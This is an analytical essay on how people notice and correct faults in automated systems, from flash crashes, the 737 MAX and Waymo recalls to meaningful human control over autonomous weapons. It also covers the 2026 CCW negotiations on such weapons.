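A group can be much better at finding errors than any of its members. Suppose five reviewers judge strikes independently, and each objects to 40% of wrongful strikes and 10% of justified ones. The share of each kind that the group stops depends on how many reviewers must object to stop a strike.

| Rule | Wrongful strikes stopped | Justified strikes stopped |
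|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer decides | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of the five can stop it | 92% | 41% |
| Three of the five must object | 32% | 1% |

Each of these reviewers misses most wrongful strikes, but if any one of them can stop a strike, fewer than one wrongful strike in twelve goes ahead. The majority rule that Lawless favours stops fewer wrongful strikes than a single reviewer would, but it hardly ever blocks a justified one. It suits decisions where delay is the greater danger, as he believes it was at Savannah River. For an irreversible strike, it makes more sense to let one objection stop the attack until someone has checked it. A ship facing a supersonic missile has no time to apply either rule.

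People can therefore correct machines without meeting the rational standard, provided they are right somewhat more often than chance, can object without being punished, and have enough time. But procedures alone are not enough, because somebody has to recognise a good objection and be willing to act on it. Commanders can ignore a red team as easily as they ignored the charity's presence in Kabul.

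The 92% could also fall to about 40% if all five reviewers rely on the same outdated map. After the Kabul strike, the military at first defended its decision. It admitted the mistake nearly three weeks later, after journalists had visited the site, interviewed the driver's colleagues and studied security camera footage from his workplace. The journalists had different evidence and no stake in defending the strike, so they did not necessarily have to be more rational than the officers to find the error.

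## How faulty automated systems are noticed, stopped and repaired

To recover from a fault, people must notice it, understand it, have the authority to act, act in time, have a fallback while the system is off, and change the system so that the fault does not return. The journalists who exposed the Kabul error, for example, could not order the military to change how it chose targets.

Noticing, stopping and repairing a faulty system often fall to different people. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) compares two crashes from 2016. Google accepted some responsibility when its self-driving car hit a bus. Tesla insisted that its customer had been in control when his car, on autopilot, drove into a truck and killed him. No driver could have repaired the sensors, but both companies promised to improve their cars.

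Designers can still give users some power to step in. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) recommends "variable autonomy", which lets users take back some functions and leave others to the machine.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that when a system goes wrong, people notice the fault 90% of the time, understand it 80% of the time, have the authority to act 90% of the time and act quickly enough 50% of the time. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four steps succeed is their product, about 32%.

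0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.32

People would stop only about a third of faults because, although they are good at three of the four steps, they have only a 50% chance of acting in time. Making the other three steps perfect would raise the share of faults stopped to 50%. Raising the chance of acting in time to 80% would alone raise it slightly more, to 52%. Better alarms are therefore mostly a waste of money if the people who hear them have no time to respond.

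The multiplication can mislead because the same conditions affect several steps. Suppose half of all faults occur in calm conditions and half in battle.

| Step | Calm | Battle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Understand it | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Have authority | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Act in time | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| **All four** | **90%** | **4%** | **47%** |

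The averages are the same as before, but people now stop 47% of faults instead of 32%. The higher overall rate is of little use to the army in battle, where it stops only 4% of faults. If it tested its procedures mostly in peacetime, it would expect to stop 90%.

Steps can also work against each other. An officer who investigates for longer understands more but is more likely to act too late. Depending on how the steps are related, the same four averages can give any overall chance from 10% to 50%.

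### Seconds to minutes: a missile warning and a moving car

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a warning of five American missiles. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had made the decision within about five minutes of the first alarm. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they could not have seen any that early in a real attack. Petrov also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Still, he later put the odds that the warning was real at about 50-50.

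Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false because he had his own idea, independent of the warning system, of what a real first strike would look like. He could also act on that judgment easily, since reporting a false alarm didn't require anyone to stop anything. The error killed no one, and engineers later had the system check its warnings against another satellite.

Most of this account comes from Petrov himself, because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret. His reasoning would have failed if the United States had planned a small strike against Soviet leaders. Petrov considered his judgment close to a coin toss, so his correct decision is weak evidence that the next officer would also decide correctly.

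In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from an automated car, most of them done in simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Holding a phone or tablet made drivers slower.

Designers who relied on the average time people need to take over from an automated car would leave many drivers with too little time. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over in the absence of an emergency, the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels 57 metres in 1.9 seconds and 771 metres in 25.7 seconds.

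These times also cover only the period until the driver first takes control, and driving well again takes longer. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car that is five seconds from an obstacle therefore needs a fallback other than its driver, such as automatic braking.

### Minutes to months: the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

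On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that every minute the program offered contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-speed trading programs that bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. Their trades made the fund's program sell faster, even though the higher volume did not mean that more people wanted to buy.

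The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the Chicago exchange that handles E-Minis stopped trading in them for five seconds. During such a pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed none of them, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011).

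Buyers returned after the pause and prices began to recover. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising. Nobody had understood or repaired the fault, but the safeguard worked because it responded to a symptom, an imbalance of orders that was about to push the price too far too fast.

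It protected only one part of the market. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in several shares, but orders for them went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. More than two minutes after the E-Mini had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, according to documents from CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

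The crash lasted only minutes, but regulators did not publish their final findings until 30 September, almost five months later. CME Group (2010) disputed their emphasis on the fund, whose contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that day, and he later pleaded guilty.

Regulators acted while the dispute continued. From June 2010, they required all American exchanges to pause trading in a major share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013, they replaced this rule with price bands and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Trading across the market stopped for 15 minutes under these wider halts on each of four days in March 2020, when prices plunged at the start of the pandemic.

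Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the new rules paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds that held many of the paused shares. Sharp price moves trigger these halts whether the cause is a malfunction or bad news, so they will sometimes stop a market that is working properly.

### Months to years: the Boeing 737 MAX

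The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing dangerously high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and flew on by hand.

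The pilots had recovered from the fault in the air without knowing that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. But their report to the mechanics did not mention that they had switched off the motor. The aircraft took off the next morning with the same fault. Its new crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now understood the basic problem. In November, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor. In December, its analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

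Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft but did not use it, relying instead on pilots to step in if MCAS malfunctioned. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor that MCAS used to lower the nose, but they were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

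Older 737s had a switch that disabled only the automatic commands and left the pilots with electric controls. On the MAX, either of the two switches cut off both the automatic commands and the electric controls. The older design had some of the variable autonomy that Methnani and colleagues recommend, and it might have helped the Ethiopian crew.

China's regulator grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The redesigned software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event and never pushes the nose down with more force than a pilot can counter by pulling back. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid, and cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, but airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime, so the industry had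 a fallback that the pilots had lacked.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis show that noticing and stopping a fault quickly does not guarantee a lasting repair. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo's safety committee began reviewing six incidents on 20 April 2026 in which a car in Phoenix had driven past signs into a freeway construction zone. Five of the six had happened the day before.

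Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a solution. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered lanes under construction near San Francisco, and the company suspended all freeway driving the next day, as The American Bazaar (2026) reports. In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles and updated their software, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). By late July, the cars were returning to freeways.

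The problem came back in October. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

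California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, but still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so the main effect was lost service. The cars could keep driving on city streets as a simple fallback. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it can restrict every car without asking thousands of owners to visit a garage.

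Changing the system was the step that failed. Cars may have entered closed lanes in the autumn for different reasons than in the spring, in which case the first repair worked but was too narrow. Waymo could learn little from the weeks without incidents in early summer, when its cars carried no passengers on freeways. The incidents were also not independent tests, since seven cars that enter the same closure on one day may reveal only one weakness.

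An earlier repair has raised similar doubts. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because some cars had passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after this update. The company seems to have fixed another fault, in how cars respond to police directing traffic, before it filed the recall for it, but that fix is only weeks old.

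Pausing an automated system can also cause injuries. Waymo says its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that were equally true on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than the driverless cars would have caused in closed lanes. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, many of them on city streets, and California can't use it to work out how likely a car is to hit a road worker.

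### Why late repairs cost more

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, changing it has become expensive and slow. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the larger problems, they had built towns and working lives around the car.

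A bad system can stay in use even after everyone agrees that it is bad. Suppose a payroll system will run for ten years and its errors cost $1 million a year. Replacing it would cost $2 million at the start, and this cost grows by half every year as more people and programs depend on it.

| Years before the fault comes to light | Losses a replacement would still prevent | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|
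| 0 | $10 million | $2 million |
| 1 | $9 million | $3 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $4.5 million |
| 3 | $7 million | $6.8 million |
| 4 | $6 million | $10.1 million |

If the managers discover the fault after four years, they can still switch the system off, but by then doing so costs more than keeping it.

In 2016, Canada's government introduced a payroll system called Phoenix after cutting about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs to save money. By mid-2017, unresolved errors in its employees' pay amounted to more than C$500 million. The advisers who could have corrected them by hand had gone, along with much of their knowledge of dozens of complicated pay agreements. Canada's auditor general called the project an "incomprehensible failure", but the government was still using Phoenix in 2025. Dismissing the advisers was enough to make the government dependent on the system, with little or no loss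 of skill among the remaining staff.

Competition also makes design decisions harder to reverse. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient version of its A320. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive training, and Boeing promised one customer, Southwest, $1 million off each MAX if the pilots needed simulator sessions. After that, any safety change that required new training also threatened sales. A regulator that grounds an aircraft for every airline avoids part of this problem, because no airline loses passengers to a competitor that keeps flying the same model.

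The MAX also shows a weakness in Collingridge's dilemma. In 2015, long before the first crash, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineer had identified the danger while the design was still fairly cheap to change, but Boeing did not act on the warning, so better forecasting would not have helped.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, and did not think that better forecasts would solve the problem. Phoenix's managers in Canada had planned to try it in one department first, but they cancelled the trial. Keeping the old system and its staff for a year or two would have looked wasteful if Phoenix had worked, which is why organisations often skip this precaution.

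### What carries over to weapons

Noticing and correcting faults in civilian automated systems depends heavily on outsiders. Passengers film robotaxis, crash investigators publish what flight recorders contained, and a foreign regulator can ground an aircraft that its home regulator still considers safe. Outsiders have a harder time finding faults in weapons, because armies classify their software and recordings and often control access to the place where a weapon struck. Survivors may not know which army attacked them or have any way to contact it. A fault may therefore go unnoticed even if the weapon's owners would be willing to repair it.

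Secrecy delayed the repair of the American Mark 14 torpedo during the Second World War, even though the submarine crews who used it were complaining. The torpedo had a magnetic device meant to set it off automatically beneath a ship. The Navy had kept the device so secret, and tested it so little, that crews learned of its faults in combat. The torpedo also ran too deep, and its contact trigger often jammed in a direct hit. Each fault hid the next, and officials at first blamed the crews. It took about 21 months of war to correct all three faults.

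Armed forces are likely to correct weapons faster when the errors hurt their own side. Crews whose torpedoes failed to explode had a strong interest in fixing them, and they survived to report the fault. Drone operators may think a strike succeeded when it destroyed the wrong truck. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Britain could investigate the deaths of its airmen and expect its ally to cooperate, but a farmer's family in enemy territory has no defence ministry to investigate for them.

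Stopping a faulty system is harder in war too. An enemy may advance as soon as an army grounds its drones, a risk Waymo does not face when it takes its cars off the freeway. An army can safely ground its drones only if it has other weapons or enough trained people to take over. It has to keep these backups even while the drones are working well, when the backups seem least necessary.

Automatic limits carry over to autonomous weapons better than full groundings do. In the earlier example, fifty drones together make ten attacks a minute, 5% of them wrongful. If the fleet had to stop after every twenty attacks until a person had reviewed the results, it would make about one wrongful attack before each review. Without the limit, it would make about 30 in an hour, if the drones had enough ammunition. Like the five-second pause in 2010, the limit would work even if nobody had yet noticed or understood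 the fault.

An enemy who learned of the limit could send decoys to use up the twenty attacks and then advance during the review. The army could keep the number secret or vary it, but the reviewer would still need pictures from the drones, which jamming might block. The limit would also have to cover every unit that could attack the same targets, or commanders might pass the targets to another unit, much as orders for Accenture shares moved from New York to other exchanges.

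Armies can also restrict a weapon's use without withdrawing it, as Waymo did when it kept its cars on city streets. A drone that confuses civilian trucks with military ones might still be safe to use against ships. Commanders can impose such a restriction in hours, well before engineers finish a repair, if they know which uses the fault affects and can set new limits on the drones.

Flight recorders are another civilian practice that armies could adopt fairly easily. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so its record would have to be stored elsewhere. The software and the operator's instructions could be saved at the base before launch, so they would survive jamming, but pictures of the final approach would have to be transmitted and might be lost. Investigators from outside the unit could then compare the record with evidence from the ground and look for errors that the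 operators had counted as hits.

Repairs need the same scrutiny. Engineers can replay recorded attacks through the new software to see whether it repeats the old mistake, and they can test it on new but similar scenes. Waymo's first repair failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes, even though civilian road crews, unlike an enemy, do not redesign their signs to fool the cars.

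## Rules for keeping weapons under human control

Automatic limits, stored records and tests of repairs protect people only if armies use them. To manage a weapon's automation well, people would have to decide before each use what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, who can stop it, and who is responsible for the result. They would have to decide again whenever the software, the enemy or the surroundings changed. Many governments call this standard "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, but they disagree about what it requires.

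### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn "meaningful human control" into requirements that engineers could design for. They argue that involving a person is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in an attack without controlling it. Their "tracking" condition requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their "tracing" condition requires that investigators be able to trace the outcome back to at least one person who understood what the weapon could do and accepted responsibility for it.

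Suppose enemy guns are shelling a town from a valley. To stop the shelling, a major sends a loitering munition there for 30 minutes to destroy the trucks that tow the guns. The major also wants to spare the civilians who still drive through the valley. The munition detects a farmer's truck pulling a long load of irrigation pipes.

If the software looks only for a truck with a long object behind it, the munition will attack the farmer, although the major would have called off the attack at a glance. This fails the tracking condition because the weapon responds to only one of the major's reasons. Software that could tell pipes from a gun barrel, and broke off the attack when the identification was uncertain, would come much closer to meeting the condition.

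Tracing depends on what people know. The manufacturer's engineers may know that the software confuses pipes with barrels, but not that the army will use it over farmland. The major knows the valley, but received the software a week ago without any warning about this weakness. Nobody knows enough to foresee the farmer's death, so the attack fails the tracing condition too. If the engineers had warned the major, the munition would still have been unable to recognise the pipes, but the major would have understood the danger and could have kept the munition away from farmland.

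Neither condition requires a human to approve each target, and an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target may meet neither. The theory is therefore more demanding than a rule about who fires the weapon, but also harder to enforce. Recognising a gun barrel is much easier than recognising that a soldier is trying to surrender, and the two conditions don't specify how many of the relevant reasons a weapon must respond to before an army may use it.

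### Schwarz's objection

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that people can have meaningful control over weapons that use AI. Most proposed rules treat a weapon as a tool whose user stays in charge. Schwarz sees it as a network of sensors, data, software and people, in which the software shapes what the people notice and how long they have to think.

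One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let vehicle crews find, identify and attack targets three times as fast as they could by hand. The crew still decides, but only from a list of "objects of interest" that the software selects. If the software is a neural network, even its engineers may not be able to tell how it chose them. Schwarz argues that such systems gradually take away the time, knowledge and mental capacity that a moral decision requires.

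This fits the Israeli officers' accounts of approving Lavender's targets, but armies choose how fast their crews must work. They can require a longer review, or show crews the original pictures before the software's list. The problem of knowledge is harder to solve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows control to rest with the people who design and test a weapon, long before a battle. That works only if testers can predict from their results how the software will behave in new places. If they can't, the safest course is to limit autonomous weapons to tasks simple enough that the weapons' behavior is predictable.

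### The Red Cross proposals and the American directive

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars.

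The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law, for example by killing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire the weapons. It wants the limit on objects because some things are military targets only temporarily. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry ordinary passengers by the time a weapon strikes it.

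Under these rules, the major could send the munition to look for the guns but not for civilian trucks that the enemy had borrowed to tow them. The rules are easier to apply than tracking and tracing because they don't depend on anyone's view of how much human judgement is enough. But they lead to odd results. An autonomous drone could destroy a tank and kill its crew, but could not attack the same soldiers after they climbed out. An army might then shell the soldiers with artillery, which could endanger more civilians than an accurate drone would.

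The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't exclude any category of lawful target. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before units receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon can complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or request instructions if it can't. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

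These reviews could catch a badly tested tank-hunting drone that the Red Cross's limits on targets would allow. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive them when there is an urgent military need, and the directive's call for "appropriate" human judgment sets no minimum. Because the directive is only a policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress, and the White House ordered a rewrite in 2026.

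Some members of Congress want a legal minimum instead. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The effect of such a law would depend on what a person has to authorise. A law that required authorisation for each target would need an exception for ship defences such as Phalanx, while the major's munition would already comply with one that required it only for the launch. American missile defence law is similarly unclear because it does not define "affirmative human decision".

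### Anthropic and the Department of War

Companies can also restrict how armies use their products. Anthropic's terms barred the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, from using Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In early 2026, the department demanded that its suppliers permit any lawful use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in February that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and offered to help the department make them more reliable.

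The department said it had no plans for either forbidden use. It argued that the law and the military chain of command should determine how soldiers use a tool, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto operations. After Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain.

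Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, so Anthropic remained barred from Pentagon contracts while that case continued.

The department has a good democratic argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But the department can change its own rules on autonomous weapons, so the contract was one of the few limits it could not lift by itself. The limit was still weak, because the department could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break and said the agreement preserved human responsibility for the use of force. Many autonomous weapons also don't need a large language model,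 as the cheap computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones suggest.

### Who is responsible when nobody chose the target

If the major's munition kills the farmer, it is unclear whom a court could punish. Existing law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, but the major never chose that truck, and the engineers wrote the software years earlier with no particular battle in mind. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, such as recklessness. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW, told Reuters that some states want new rules to close such gaps.

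In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, rejected the idea of a gap in responsibility. He argued that people still decide how to program a weapon and when to use it. He held that a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a situation where its use will predictably result in war crimes is as responsible for them as if the commander had aimed it.

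Schmitt's argument becomes stronger as fleets grow. If a commander launches 40 munitions, each with an independent 5% chance of attacking something it should not, the chance of at least one such attack is 87%.

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The commander cannot predict which munition will go wrong, but has strong reason to expect that one will. Whether the decision to launch the munitions is criminal would depend on what else the commander knew, the likely harm to civilians and the military value of the attack.

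Schmitt's argument doesn't cover a commander who carefully uses a well-tested weapon that makes a rare and unexpected error. Nobody is guilty in that case, but the same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions. The country that launched the weapon may still owe compensation, although the farmer's family may have no practical way to claim it. Autonomous weapons could make such cases much more common. They could also divide the knowledge needed to prevent these errors among so many people that no one knows enough to be convicted.

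Recording errors would make it harder for commanders to escape responsibility. The first time a munition mistakes pipes for a gun, the commander who used it may be blameless. If the army then tells every commander about the mistake, the next one to use the munition over farmland can't claim ignorance. An army that doesn't investigate its errors therefore protects its commanders from blame.

### Whether requiring a human works

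Many rules address responsibility by requiring a person to review the machine's recommendations. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies from civilian government. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can also make a faulty system seem acceptable and let agencies and manufacturers shift blame to the person overseeing it. He wanted agencies to present evidence that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and that their form of human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

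A later experiment supports his scepticism. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so requiring a human to decide did not prevent the discrimination.

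Neither study concerned weapons, and a reviewer who makes an army's decisions less accurate overall can still reduce the number of wrongful attacks. Green's demand for evidence would still be useful in war. An army could test its officers with planted false targets, as airports test their X-ray screeners, as long as a safeguard stopped anyone from attacking those targets. If the officers missed too many, the army could give them more time or better information. A rule that required officers to catch a minimum share of the false targets would be harder to satisfy without checking each target than a rule that only required a signature.

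### The experts' text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, the CCW's expert group reached consensus on what an international agreement might contain. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), its definition covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without a human operator intervening.

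In den Bosch told delegates, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. It applies when people choose only a category of target and the system finds the members, but not when people have already identified the specific group to attack, such as a particular formation. The definition therefore probably wouldn't cover the missile fired at a known flotilla, but it would cover the major's munition.

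The definition could also cover more than its drafters intended. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a military network, one sensor may find a target, a computer may confirm it and a separate weapon may attack it, and that this combination may change from one attack to the next. A sensor that is not a weapon might then need a legal review because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

Negotiators weakened other parts of the text to reach consensus. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, included a paragraph telling states not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of war. In den Bosch dropped this paragraph in the final week. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, but "should" might weaken obligations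 states already had.

The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out further safeguards, relying on documents and three sources, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). One safeguard required humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that in the last 15 hours US and Russian diplomats removed wording about "predictable and reliable" operation. The ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential just weeks earlier. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

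### What Russia and the United States want

Russia and the United States explained their positions the following week, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for new bans or restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war in some respects. It agreed that humans must control them, but wanted each state to decide how.

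The American delegate praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they meet their obligations.

Existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a treaty that merely repeated it would achieve little. But states disagree about what the law requires. Turkey accepted the September text only on the understanding that its references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons would go beyond existing law, so arguing that the law is sufficient does not rebut the proposal.

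### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

When the CCW's member states met in Geneva in November, most wanted to go further. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement midway through the conference. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week.

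| Time | What the draft committed states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or one or more "instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
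| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The final decision, on 21 November, gave states two years but left open whether the result would be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The Swiss chair nevertheless called the decision a significant achievement.

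The absence of the word "negotiate" from the mandate may matter less than the consensus rule. States can still write a treaty under a mandate to "elaborate", and Russia or the United States could have blocked one even if the mandate had said "negotiate". But because states have not agreed to aim for prohibitions or restrictions, opponents can spend the two years arguing about what kind of document to write.

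### Other routes to a treaty

Panama had already suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any member propose a new protocol. If a majority agrees, the UN must call a conference to consider it. The CCW has 128 members, so a majority is 65, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that 66 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Some of those 66 might not want to bypass Russia and the United States, though, and the conference might still work by consensus.

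The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. In 2025, the Assembly took up a resolution that, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), urged CCW members to finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation".

A group of willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as Canada and others did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. An autonomous weapons treaty would not bind the main producers if they stayed out, but it could still stop its members from buying the weapons or supplying parts, and make using them more embarrassing for states that had not joined.

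Russia and South Africa both oppose moving the talks out of the CCW, although South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate. With several competing sets of rules, states could more easily choose the weakest. States may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

### Checking whether states comply

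A treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Two drones can have the same camera, computer, antenna and warhead, even if one waits for a person to mark a target and the other finds its own. A technician may be able to turn one into the other with a software update. Counting drones, as inspectors can count missiles, would not reveal how many are autonomous.

The September definition makes this harder, because a drone that isn't "capable" of attacking alone may become so after an update. If inspectors counted every such drone, they would include many that armies only ever fly by hand. Physical features can settle some cases. A drone with no antenna or other link can't receive a command to stop, but an antenna doesn't prove that anyone used it.

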